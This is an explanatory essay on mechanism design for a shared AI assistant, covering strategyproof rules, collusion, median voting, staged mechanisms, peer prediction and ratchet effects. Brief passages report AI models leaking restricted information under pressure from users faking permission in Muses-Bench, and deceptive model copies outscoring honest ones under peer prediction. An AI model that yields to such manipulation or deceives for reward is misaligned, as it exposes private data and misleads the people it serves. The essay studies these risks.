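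Strategyproofness still helps when the alternative is easy to exploit. Hoshino and colleagues cite two experiments in which misreporting was widespread under the Boston procedure. They also cite Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle, whose participants were mostly honest under deferred acceptance. Under the Boston procedure, many misreported but didn't find the lie that would have helped them most, even after repeated practice.

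Higher stakes don't eliminate these mistakes. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied the use of deferred acceptance to assign applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Applicants could list the same programme with and without a scholarship. The scholarship had no conditions, so hardly anyone could have preferred to go without it. Yet roughly a fifth of the applicants whose choices could be compared this way ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. Weaker applicants did this more often, perhaps because they thought that asking for less would improve their chances.

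Such mistakes can hurt other people too. Suppose the assistant takes the median of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's ideal hours of maintenance, which are 20, 30 and 70. If Ana says 50 because she wrongly believes an extreme report will count against her, the median rises from 30 to 50. The result is then 30 hours from Ana's ideal instead of 10, and 20 hours from Ben's, which it had matched exactly. A strategyproof rule gives Ana no reason to misreport, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant learns what she wants.

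### Making honesty obvious

The economist Shengwu Li argued in 2017 that people often lie under strategyproof rules because it takes difficult reasoning to see that honesty is best. He proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a person might depart from it, the worst result she could get by sticking to it is at least as good as the best she could get by departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy. People can then recognise their best strategy without working through each thing the others might do.

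Suppose an item is worth $100 to you in a sealed second-price auction. If you bid $100, the worst result is that you gain nothing. If you bid $110, the best result is that nobody else bids and you get the item for free, a gain of $100. Bidding $100 would also have got you the item for free in that case, and bidding $110 is never better against the same opposing bids. But someone who only compares the worst result of bidding $100 with the best result of bidding $110 will miss this.

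An ascending clock makes the comparison much easier. The price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left pays the price at which the previous one quit. If the item is worth $100 to you, quitting below $100 gives you nothing, and staying until $100 can't make you worse off. At $100, the best you can do by staying is break even. The clock and the sealed auction give the item to the same person at the same price if everyone plays well, but only the clock is obviously strategyproof.

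Li tested this prediction with paid participants. In his sealed second-price auctions, about half the bids followed the dominant strategy and about 40 percent were too high. Bidders came closer to the dominant strategy in clock auctions. Shah and colleagues combined his results with those of a later experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch, and estimate that the clock cut the average error from 9.3 to 3.5 percent. Li also found that people made fewer mistakes in a serial dictatorship when they chose in turn than when they submitted rankings in advance.

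This last result suggests a small change to random dictatorship, in which the assistant draws a person first and then asks only that person. If Ana submits a ballot before the draw, honesty isn't obviously dominant, because the worst result of naming X (the assistant draws Chloe and does Z, worth $100 to Ana) is worse than the best result of naming Y (it draws someone else who named X, worth $500). If Ana is asked only after she is drawn, she chooses between $500, $400 and $100. The odds are the same under both versions, and the assistant asks fewer questions when it draws first.

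Other escapes are harder to adapt. A majority vote between two projects fails Li's test because Ana may be outvoted when she votes for the project she prefers, while the others may choose that project even if she votes against it. The median rule and VCG with sealed reports fail for the same reason. Most people presumably understand that voting against their favourite can't help it, so Li's test seems too strict as a test of what people can work out.

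Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that merely describing a sealed auction as a clock auction made people bid more truthfully. Bidders were told to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out, but they still submitted it in advance, so the description didn't make the auction obviously strategyproof. An assistant could do something similar by showing Ana, before she reports her ideal hours, what would happen if she reported more or less. It could use invented reports from the others to avoid revealing the real ones.

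### When an AI agent reports for someone

Some of these mistakes may disappear if people leave the reporting to an AI agent. Hoshino and colleagues tested this with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since overtaken by newer models. In each trial, five agents each received an applicant's true ranking and submitted a ranking for that applicant, which could differ from the true one. The researchers used five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

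Under random serial dictatorship, the agents were honest 99 to 100 percent of the time. For deferred acceptance and its adjusted version, the agents received the same instructions as the people in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment. On the two sets of preferences where lying can pay under the adjusted version, the results were:

| Procedure | People who were honest | Agents who were honest |
|---|---|---|
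| Deferred acceptance (strategyproof) | about 55% | 95% |
| Adjusted version (not strategyproof) | about 70% | 87% |

Unlike the people, the agents were more honest when honesty was a dominant strategy. Under the Boston procedure they lied often, and their lies frequently got them a better place. Under the adjusted version their lies often backfired, so the agents did not always work out their best strategy. Gemini also lied under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof but complicated, and its honesty there was typically between 70 and 90 percent.

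Hoshino and colleagues noticed that the agents sometimes named a procedure and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, though the instructions mentioned neither. The agents may therefore have recalled textbook results instead of working out what to do. If so, they could be less reliable under a rule an office invented for its own assistant. The researchers suggest publishing explanations of such rules, so that future models can learn from them.

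The auction experiments of Shah and colleagues show more directly what a capable agent does when honesty isn't the best strategy. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium is for each to bid two-thirds of their value. GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, kept every bid within 2 percent of that amount. In a second-price auction, where honest bidding is best, the same model with the same goal of maximising profit bid its true value with an average error of only 0.2 percent of the average value.

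Less capable models were more erratic. GPT-4o was off by 8.7 percent on average in the second-price auction, mostly because it bid too little, whereas people mostly bid too much. The small model Llama 3 8B was off by 55 percent. In the clock auction, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy at the outset and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids.

If principals start using capable agents, strategyproof rules should therefore work better than they do when people report for themselves, and manipulable rules may work worse. This strengthens the case for strategyproofness, because the argument for tolerating a little manipulation relies partly on people not noticing their opportunities to manipulate. But an agent can only report the preferences its user gives it, and a user who distrusts the rule may exaggerate to her own agent.

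There is less evidence on voting, which is closer to the choice that Ana, Ben and Chloe face. Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules, often with only partial information about the other votes. The networks learned to exploit the Borda rule fairly easily, but had more trouble with instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote.

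*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for language models. In each of 600 small elections, the test gives a model a true ranking, a voting rule and everyone else's ballots, and a program checks every possible ballot to see whether a lie would help. The test separates useful lies from failed attempts and from lies told when none could help. It also compares instructions to vote sincerely with instructions to vote strategically, which matters because a company could give its employees' agents either instruction. The paper gives the design and baselines, but no results for language models.

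### What researchers have tested in shared assistants

Researchers have also begun to test assistants with several users. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Muses-Bench, gives 26 models three kinds of task. In one, users with different ranks send conflicting instructions, and the model must decide which to follow and then carry them out. In another, the model guards restricted information, such as salaries, while serving the people who may see it. In the last, it schedules a meeting by asking people when they are free. The best scores out of 100 are:

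| Ability | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which instructions to follow | 97.3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Carrying them out | 93.4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Keeping restricted information private | 100.0 | GPT-5.2 |
| Helping people who have permission | 97.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 80.1 | GLM-5.3 |

High privacy scores can be misleading, because a model can protect information by refusing everyone. GPT-5.2 scored only 61.2 for helping people with permission, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.3 for privacy. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, had the best average, 90.5.

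Nearly every model became less accurate at following instructions when users gave conflicting ones. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 91.2 percent for GLM-5.3, from 94.2 to 86.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 86 to 62 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Scheduling also got worse when users didn't reveal all their constraints at the start. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2 to 75.0 percent.

Some of the benchmark's simulated users lie. They claim permission they don't have, play a role or apply pressure to get restricted information. Several models resisted less over time. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Yang and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs checks outside the model. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) presents a system with such checks. Ordinary software looks up each person's permissions before the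 model writes anything, gives the model only the information that concerns that person, and checks the reply afterwards. With four models, the system protected restricted information against every type of attack in the benchmark and helped authorised users more than the models did on their own.

This solution works because an organisation has a record of who may see the salaries. There is no similar record of how much Ana values X, so the software has nothing to check her claim against. Muses-Bench doesn't test such claims, because it fixes the users' goals and priorities in advance.

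Related studies also leave the question open. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) examines how language models choose one of five options for two users, but the researchers supply the users' ratings, so nobody can misreport them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the incentive to misreport. It holds an AI agent's answer and evidence fixed and compares the confidence the agent reports under different payoff rules, including one that rewards the agent only for having its answer selected. But reported confidence can be checked against later events, unlike Ana's reported liking for X.

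No published experiment seems to have tested whether people misreport their preferences to a shared AI assistant. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with a method that auction researchers have used for decades. The experimenter would assign each participant a value for every project, pay each participant their assigned value for the project the assistant chose, and compare what participants told the assistant with their assigned values.

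## What happens when all the principals misreport at once

When honesty is a dominant strategy, it is each principal's best choice whatever the others do. But the assistant chooses the right outcome only if all the principals are honest, and the experiments on auctions and matching suggest that some people won't be. Principals may also agree to misreport, because two people may be able to gain by lying together even under a strategyproof rule.

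### A free lie for two under VCG

Ana and Chloe both prefer X to Y. Suppose each reports that X is worth $2,000 to her and gives her other values honestly. X wins with a reported total of $4,100. VCG charges Ana only for the loss she appears to impose on the others. That loss is zero because Chloe's exaggeration would make X win even without Ana. The same is true of Chloe, so neither pays anything.

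| Who reports $2,000 for X | Ana's value minus payment | Ben's | Chloe's | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 450 | 150 | 1,250 |
| Ana only | 50 | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Chloe only | 500 | 100 | −200 | 900 |
| Both | 500 | 100 | 300 | 900 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own report. Ana already gets her favourite project and pays nothing. Chloe would rather have Z, but it would cost her $1,800. Ben would have to pay $3,450 to get Y. Honest reporting by all three is also an equilibrium, and it is much better for the group.

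Both liars take a risk. If Ana goes back to honest reporting, Chloe pays $500 for a project worth $300 to her. But Ana gets X for free either way, so she gains nothing by switching, and the agreement needs some trust but no one to enforce it.

Second-price auctions have the same weakness. *Bidder collusion* (2006) shows that a cartel unable to control its members' bids can still suppress all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. In a second-price auction, the cartel's designated winner can bid high without paying more, so another member would have to overpay to beat them. In a first-price auction, the designated winner must bid low to profit, so another member can outbid them cheaply.

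Ausubel and Milgrom show in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that even bidders who would otherwise lose can collude profitably under VCG. In their example, one company will pay $2 billion for two broadcasting licences together, and two others will pay $0.5 billion each for one licence. If everyone bids honestly, the first company wins both. If the other two each bid $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing. The problem disappears if every bidder treats the licences as substitutes, for example if the first company would pay $1 billion for either one alone. But that condition concerns items that go to separate owners, so it doesn't help with a project that everybody shares.

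A single bidder with two identities can use the same trick. If Ana could open a second account with the assistant, she could report $900 for X from one account and $500 from the other. X would win, and neither account would owe anything.

Some joint lies leave the choice of project unchanged. If Ana reports $700 for Y instead of $400, Ben no longer appears to change the result, and his $250 payment falls to zero. Ana still pays nothing, so Ben could give her $100 and keep the other $150. Only the recipient of the VCG payments loses. Green and Laffont proved that no other choice of Groves payments would prevent all such agreements.

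### Why medians resist groups

Suppose the assistant again takes the median of the ideal maintenance hours, which are 20 for Ana, 30 for Ben and 70 for Chloe. The result can rise above 30 only if Ana or Ben reports more than 30, and both would be worse off if it did. It can fall below 30 only if Ben or Chloe reports less than 30, and both would be worse off if it did. In general, a group can move the median by misreporting only if at least one of its members ends up worse off.

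Chloe could pay for that help. If Ben also reports 70, the median rises to 70. Suppose Ana and Ben each lose $1 for every hour between the result and their ideal. The change then costs each of them $40. If Chloe loses $5 an hour, she gains $200 and can compensate Ben. The group gains too, because the median doesn't reflect how much she cares and the bribe corrects for that. If she loses only $1.50 an hour, she gains $60, which still covers Ben's $40, but the group ends up $20 worse off because nobody compensates Ana.

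Groups can also trade votes across separate questions without money. Suppose the assistant could take on two extra tasks. The first is worth $300 to Ana and costs Chloe $100. The second is worth $300 to Chloe and costs Ana $100. Each costs Ben $250. If everyone votes honestly, the majority rejects both. If Ana and Chloe vote for both, each gains $200, but Ben loses $500.

Members of this agreement can gain by cheating, unlike members of the one under VCG. If Chloe keeps her promise, Ana can vote against the second task and gain $300 instead of $200. A secret ballot makes the trade less likely because cheating is hard to detect, although colleagues who vote every month may keep their promises to preserve the arrangement.

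Vote trading could affect both the issue-by-issue votes that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose and the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which comes close to a majority vote on each feature. The median method's guarantee limits what one labeller can gain by lying while everyone else's data stays the same.

Under random dictatorship, a joint lie can help everybody. In the earlier coin-toss example, two people with opposite favourites each expect 0.3 from the draw, but both value a middle option at 0.4. If they agree to name the middle option, they get it for certain. Each would gain by secretly naming their favourite instead, so they would need to trust each other. Among Ana, Ben and Chloe, no group can gain from a joint lie unless somebody pays.

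### When a group has to do the work

If the work weight β is above the bound that Fickinger and colleagues give, misleading work harms a person more than the assistant's action could ever benefit her. Partners can't raise that maximum benefit, so every group member who does misleading work ends up worse off, however many others join in.

This changes if members compensate one another. One person can then do misleading work for the benefit of the whole group. She loses at least γβ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and inferior work. A group of *c* people can gain up to *cM* between them, where *M* is the most that the assistant's action can be worth to one person. The sufficient condition therefore rises from β > *M*/γ to

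β > *cM*/γ.

Using the actual values gives a tighter bound. Ana and Ben together value Y at $1,100 and Z at $300, so they can't gain more than $800 in total from the assistant's choice. The cheapest misleading work costs Ana $100β. With compensation, a β above 8 therefore makes all three honest under any mechanism, compared with 4 without compensation.

The change is larger under plurality voting, where honest work was a dominant strategy once β exceeded 2/3. If Ana works on Y, the assistant chooses Y instead of breaking a three-way tie, and that choice is worth $67 to her and $367 to Ben. Ana and Ben together gain as long as β is below about 4.3. Chloe loses $183, so the three gain in total only if β is below 2.5. At a β of 3, Ben would still be willing to pay Ana to waste a month of her work, though the group would lose $50 overall.

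Ben can also see whether Ana does what he paid her to do. A secret ballot would hide that, but the assistant can learn from work only by watching it, and colleagues can often watch it too.

### When everyone exaggerates separately

People can misreport at the same time without agreeing to. Suppose the assistant takes the mean of the reported maintenance hours, and each report must be between 0 and 100. As before, Chloe can raise the mean from 40 to 50 by reporting 100. Ana and Ben then have a reason to report 0, and if they both do, the mean falls to about 33.

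Now nobody can gain by changing their report. Ana and Ben want fewer hours but can't report less than 0, and Chloe wants more but can't report more than 100. She ends up with fewer hours than if everyone had been honest.

The assistant is badly wrong about what each person wants, but its decision is reasonable. The distances between the result and the three ideals add up to about 53 hours, compared with 60 for the mean of honest reports and 50 for their median. Whatever the three ideals are, the equilibrium result is the median of those ideals and two fixed votes, at about 33 and 67. Taking that median is one of Moulin's strategyproof rules. The designers could use that rule directly, get the same result, and learn what people want.

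A feature-matching robot also copies an average, so similar contests can arise between demonstrators. The experiments by Fickinger and colleagues had only one strategic person. If two people both exaggerate, the result depends on the limits of the feature. Suppose one wants the robot to carry 0.9 loads of compost an hour and the other wants 0.1. The second can't carry fewer than 0 loads. If the first can carry 1.8, the average is exactly 0.9, and she gets the rate she wants because only the other person has reached a limit.

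Methods that protect training from a dishonest minority don't solve this. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several that assume only a fraction of the data is corrupted. These methods rely on the honest data that remains, but if everyone exaggerates, there is none. Suppose the assistant discards the report furthest from the others. In the equilibrium above, it discards Chloe's 100 and averages two reports of 0, so it does no maintenance, which is worse for all three than 33 hours. Even if everyone is honest, it discards Chloe's 70 because her tastes are unusual.

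### Principals who know one another's preferences

Colleagues often know each other's preferences well, so the assistant could ask each person about everyone's. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all know the full table of values, and each submits a copy to the assistant. If the assistant accepts any table that at least two of them submit, honesty is an equilibrium, because a lone liar can't change the result. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to submit the same false table, whichever false table they choose.

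In the 1970s, the economist Eric Maskin asked when a mechanism can avoid this problem, so that all its equilibria lead to the right outcome. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) summarise his answer in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*: the target rule must satisfy a condition now called *Maskin monotonicity*. Suppose the rule chooses Y, and then people's preferences change. If everyone still likes Y at least as much as each option they previously liked no better than Y, the rule must still choose Y.

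To prove this, suppose some combination of actions is an equilibrium that leads to Y, so nobody prefers any outcome they could get by acting differently. If rankings then change but Y doesn't fall in anyone's, this is still true, so the same actions are still an equilibrium and still lead to Y.

Choosing the project with the highest total value fails this condition. Suppose Ben's value for Y falls from $700 to $250. Y is still his favourite, so it hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. But its total value falls to $800, so X, at $900, becomes the best project. Without payments, no mechanism can guarantee the best project at every equilibrium in both cases, even if all three principals know how much Ben values Y.

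In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that staged mechanisms with payments can achieve much more. Aghion and colleagues explain the idea with an example from Oliver Hart and Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether an item is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but a court can't tell which. The buyer is supposed to pay the item's true value.

1. The buyer states the value. If he says 14, he pays 14 and the process ends.
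2. If he says 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge him.
3. If she challenges him, he pays a fine of 9 and may buy the item for 6. If he buys it, she receives the fine as well as the price. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 too, and each of them has an even chance of getting the item.

Suppose the item is worth 14 and the buyer says 10. If challenged, he would accept the offer to buy it for 6, because buying gives him 8 and refusing gives him 7 on average. The seller would collect 15, so she challenges him. He loses 1, whereas he would have broken even by telling the truth. If the item is really worth 10, the buyer is honest and would refuse the offer, because buying gives him 4 and refusing gives him 5. The seller would lose by challenging him, so she doesn't.

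Small doubts can undermine this reasoning. Suppose the buyer and seller each have a slightly unreliable impression of the value, but the buyer's is much more reliable. If the seller expects him to be honest and he says 10 when she thought the value was 14, she concludes that she was mistaken and doesn't challenge him, so he can lie safely. The same might happen if Ben thought Ana loved X and then heard her say she preferred Y, since she presumably knows her own tastes better than he does.

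Aghion and colleagues prove that, for any target rule that isn't strategyproof, arbitrarily small doubts of this kind can remove every equilibrium of Moore and Repullo's mechanisms in which both people are always honest. They also prove that if the target rule violates Maskin monotonicity, small doubts can create a bad equilibrium in any staged mechanism with finitely many strategies.

Whether a mechanism still works when people have doubts depends on what they doubt. In *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, Eccles and Wegner (2016) assume that people are certain of their own preferences and slightly unsure about other people's. With two people, mechanisms in which one moves and the other responds then still work, but longer ones often fail. For example, a firm offers a wage and a worker accepts or refuses it. The worker knows whether the job is worth taking, so the firm's offer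 doesn't make her doubt her own preferences.

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a staged mechanism with 348 students in their main sessions. The item was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price was half the value he stated. Even when both sides knew the value for certain, buyers whose item was worth 70 lied more than 30 percent of the time. Sellers challenged over 90 percent of these lies and fewer than 5 percent of honest statements, so lying usually lost money.

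Many buyers lied because they feared that the seller would challenge them even if they told the truth. In this version, the seller could also challenge a buyer who stated the high value. An honest buyer made 35 if the seller accepted his statement but lost 25 if she challenged it. A buyer who lied could guarantee himself at least 20. When the researchers prevented challenges to high statements, lying fell sharply.

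In other rounds, each person's information about the value was wrong 5 or 10 percent of the time. As a result, the share of buyers who lied rose by 15 to 25 percentage points, and buyers didn't improve with practice. An error rate of 1 percent did as much harm as 5 percent. Colleagues who have worked together for years could easily misjudge each other more often than that.

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) report more encouraging results in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*. Their two-stage mechanisms begin with simultaneous reports and still work when people have small doubts. In experiments, one of them produced more honesty than several earlier designs, with or without such doubts. It still relies on principals knowing one another's preferences well.

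### Scoring reports against each other

*Peer prediction* uses a weaker link between people. It scores each person's report by how much it helps to predict somebody else's, so the assistant doesn't need to know the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models that answer questions. A separate model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's score is

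log(probability after seeing their answer) − log(probability before).

Suppose Ben and Chloe each have an impression of whether Ana prefers X to Y. Each impression is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two agree 80 percent of the time. If the assistant knows this and understands how they are answering, Ben's average scores are:

| What Ben and Chloe do | Ben's average score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.19 |
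| Ben alone reverses his answers | −0.64 |
| Both always say yes | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.19 |

Everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, but so is everyone always saying yes. If Chloe says yes regardless, Ben's answer can't help to predict hers, so honesty doesn't raise his score. Qiu and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same beliefs about how answers are related, no equilibrium gives higher scores than honesty. But scores stay the same if everyone reverses their answers, so Ben and Chloe could mislead the assistant about Ana without lowering theirs. And if Ben cares which project the assistant chooses, the reward for a high score must outweigh what he could gain by lying.

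The method also requires the principals' reports to be related. Ben's opinion of a document's accuracy may help predict Chloe's, because both have read it. But his liking for Y may be unrelated to whether she likes Z, and then even honest answers score zero on average. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities.

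Honesty is also harder to guarantee when people hold different beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that it is still nearly optimal if the participants and experts are numerous and varied enough. For example, if there are three possible answers and the two measures of variation in their formula add up to 1, about 680 participants and as many experts are enough to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that the gain from lying is less than 0.1, but the formula offers no guarantee for three colleagues.

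Their theorems also cover only cases where a single participant lies. In one test with four copies of the same model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two copies were deceptive. With a smaller model as the expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

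## Can work be faked once the principals know the assistant learns from it?

Fickinger and colleagues trust work when the work weight β is high enough that a person loses more by misleading the assistant than she can gain. Both depend on things the model fixes in advance, such as how long the assistant acts on what it saw, whether a project is worth doing twice, how hard each project is for each person, and who actually does the work.

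### A short display and a long memory

Under plurality voting, working on Y instead of X costs Ana $100 for each month the assistant watches and gains her about $67 for each month it acts on what it saw. If it watches for one month and then acts for a year, she gives up $100 and gets about $800. The designers would have to make it watch for more than eight months to keep her honest. Her faked work happens to lead the assistant to the best project, but it also leaves a false record of her tastes, which may harm later decisions.

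If the assistant keeps watching while it acts, Ana has to keep faking her work. Whether this deters her depends on how much the assistant remembers. Suppose it acts each month on the previous month's work alone, and Ben and Chloe always work on their favourites. Each false month costs Ana $100 and gains her $67, so she stays honest. Now suppose it looks back over twelve months and takes each person's most frequent project as their vote. Ana has to work on Y in only seven of them, which costs her $700 a year and gains her $800, so faking becomes profitable. But an assistant with a short memory loses evidence that would help it understand people who choose inconsistently.

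Economists have studied a related problem, the *ratchet effect*, in factories and planned economies. People hold back because whoever is watching will respond to good work by demanding more or paying less. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes an account from Stanley Mathewson's 1931 study of American workers. In one tyre plant, pieceworkers pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and management cut the rate. After that, the workers knew $7 was the most they could earn and took care not to produce more.

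*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) models a planner who deals with a firm over two periods. The firm knows how productive it is, but the planner doesn't. After the first period, the planner infers what it can from the firm's output and sets new terms. A productive firm earns more if the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it may produce less than it could in the first period. The planner would like to promise not to use what it learns, but can't make the promise binding. The paper shows that the planner may then do better to offer a larger bonus per unit at the start than it would in a one-off deal, so that productive firms reveal themselves.

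A shared assistant could create the same incentive. If it gives most of its time to whoever seems to be struggling, Ana has a reason to work slowly. The designers could promise to delete the evidence after a month, but a company that later replaces the assistant may want to give the old logs to the new one.

Charness and colleagues tested the effect with students in France, who played firms and skilled workers while a computer played the unskilled workers. A skilled worker first chose high or low output. The firm saw the output but not the skill, and then set the fee that the worker had to pay in a second stage, which counted twice as much as the first. A skilled worker could expect these payoffs:

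| Worker's first choice | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High output, followed by a high fee | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Low output, followed by a low fee | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 |

Skilled workers chose low output 61 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in rounds with only one stage. They were right to worry, because firms charged the high fee after 93 percent of high outputs and only 12 percent of low ones. As with β, whether hiding is worthwhile depends on how long the future is. Hiding cost a worker 12.5 and saved 18 for every period as long as the first stage, so it would not have been worthwhile if the second stage had been less than about 0.7 times as long as the first.

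Hiding nearly disappeared when people could change partners. With two firms competing for each worker, skilled workers always chose high output, and with two workers competing for each firm, they did so 88 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, Ana would have less to gain from misleading the shared assistant if she could easily use another one. An earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri found little hiding even without competition. Charness and colleagues suggest this may be because that experiment's game was harder to follow.

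Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, found the effect in real work. Participants stuffed envelopes for a university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents for each envelope in the first. Under some rules, finishing more than 29 could halve the rate in the second period:

| When the rate fell | Share who finished 29 or fewer |
|---|---|
| Never | 24% |
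| If the worker finished more than 29 | 71% |
| If at least four workers in a group of seven did | 29% |
| The same group rule, after three minutes of discussion | 53% |

Under the group rule, people seem to have relied on others to hold back. An assistant that learned only from a team's combined work might therefore see more honest work, though it would learn less about each member. But three minutes of conversation brought back much of the hiding, and colleagues can talk whenever they like.

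### How listeners train a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme scores.

Participants used a music player for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. For the first session, the researchers instructed everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they randomly split participants into three groups, which were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes,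 that it would give more weight to listening time, or nothing new about how it learned. The player in fact chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups came from what people believed.

People who were told that likes and dislikes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who were told that listening time mattered. (The paper's abstract gives a ratio of 1.9, but these averages give 1.8.) People who were told nothing new fell in between. People who expected recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song.

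Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47 percent described doing so on other services, 28 percent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its counts varied a good deal between runs. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others ignored songs they liked so that the service wouldn't play too many similar ones.

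Many of these listeners were trying to help the algorithm, like the woman who lingered over her roses to teach her robot gardener. They weren't competing with anyone over whose music would play. The trial is therefore good evidence that people notice what an algorithm learns from and adjust their behavior, but it doesn't show how many would mislead a shared assistant at a colleague's expense.

It also gives some support to the idea behind β. People give up nothing by liking a song, and likes changed a lot. Listening to a bad song or skipping a good one means losing some enjoyment, and people who were told that listening time mattered didn't significantly change their average listening time, though there was weak evidence that they varied their listening times more. Still, the people who expected recommendations cut songs short to get through more of them, so they seem to have accepted a small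 loss of enjoyment to get better music later.

### Leaving the favourite to the assistant

Fickinger and colleagues add the value of a person's own work to the value of the assistant's. This makes sense for weeding a large garden, where there is always more to do. It fails for a project that only needs doing once. If Ben finishes Y and the assistant does Y again, the second Y is worth nothing.

Suppose X, Y and Z each need doing only once, and Ben has a free month before the assistant starts. To keep things simple, the assistant already has good estimates of everyone's values and will do the best project that is still unfinished. Ben's options are:

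| Ben works on | The assistant then does | Value to Ben | Value to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 800 | 2,150 |
| Y | X | 800 | 2,150 |
| Z | Y | 900 | 2,100 |

Ben likes Y best by far, but he should do Z, his second choice, and leave Y to the assistant. The group loses only $50, but if the assistant treats the month as new evidence, it will conclude that Z is his favourite. If Ana had the free month instead, she would get $900 by doing either X or Y and leaving the other to the assistant. She would no longer face the $100 loss that discouraged her from working on Y, so she might do Y simply because it is more convenient.

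Watching for longer doesn't raise β here, because Ben can finish Y only once. Y is also worth the same to him whoever finishes it, so β stays at 1. This never exceeds the bound *M*/γ, because the gap γ can't be larger than the highest value *M*.

In economics, a *public good* benefits everyone, whoever provides it, and *free-riding* means leaving others to provide it. Suppose Ben could also spend his month on a private task worth $250 to him and nothing to Ana or Chloe. He would get $950 by doing the private task and leaving Y to the assistant. The three would get $1,500 between them instead of $2,150, and the assistant would have no evidence that Ben wants Y, though nobody wants it more. Cardella and Depew's participants free-rode on each other's restraint in much the same way, and the researchers cite many public-goods experiments that found at least some free-riding.

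People's work can still be a good guide to their preferences if they gain something from doing it themselves, such as credit, practice or enjoyment. If every project were worth more than 1.2 times as much to Ben when he did it himself, he would go back to working on Y. The assistant could also allow for what people expect it to do. If it knows that Ben is counting on it for Y, it can correctly infer from his month on Z only that he prefers Z to X. But if it is wrong about what he expects, it will misread his work again.

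### When the same work costs people different amounts

People also choose work that suits their skills. Suppose X involves a lot of programming, and Ana programs so slowly that she could finish only half of it in a month. Her month is then worth $250 to her if she spends it on X and $400 if she spends it on Y. She still wants the assistant to do X, but she works on Y herself. Raising β makes this more likely, because a high work weight encourages her to do the work she gains most from doing herself, which the assistant mistakes for the work she wants it to do.

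Differences in spare time cause a similar problem. If the assistant judges how much people care by the hours they put in, it will favour whoever has the fewest other duties. Designers can't equalise free time the way they can equalise a budget of votes.

Governments face this difficulty when they make people spend time or effort to get aid, hoping that only those who need it will bother. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea in 400 Indonesian villages, with a cash programme meant for roughly the poorest 5 percent. In half the villages, officials visited households that seemed likely to qualify and enrolled those that passed a test based on their possessions. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the same test.

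Asking people to apply worked better. The households that received aid in those villages consumed 21 percent less per person than recipients elsewhere, and the very poorest were twice as likely to get it. But only about 60 percent of the very poor applied. Making it harder to apply by moving registration sites further away didn't help, because rich and poor dropped out alike.

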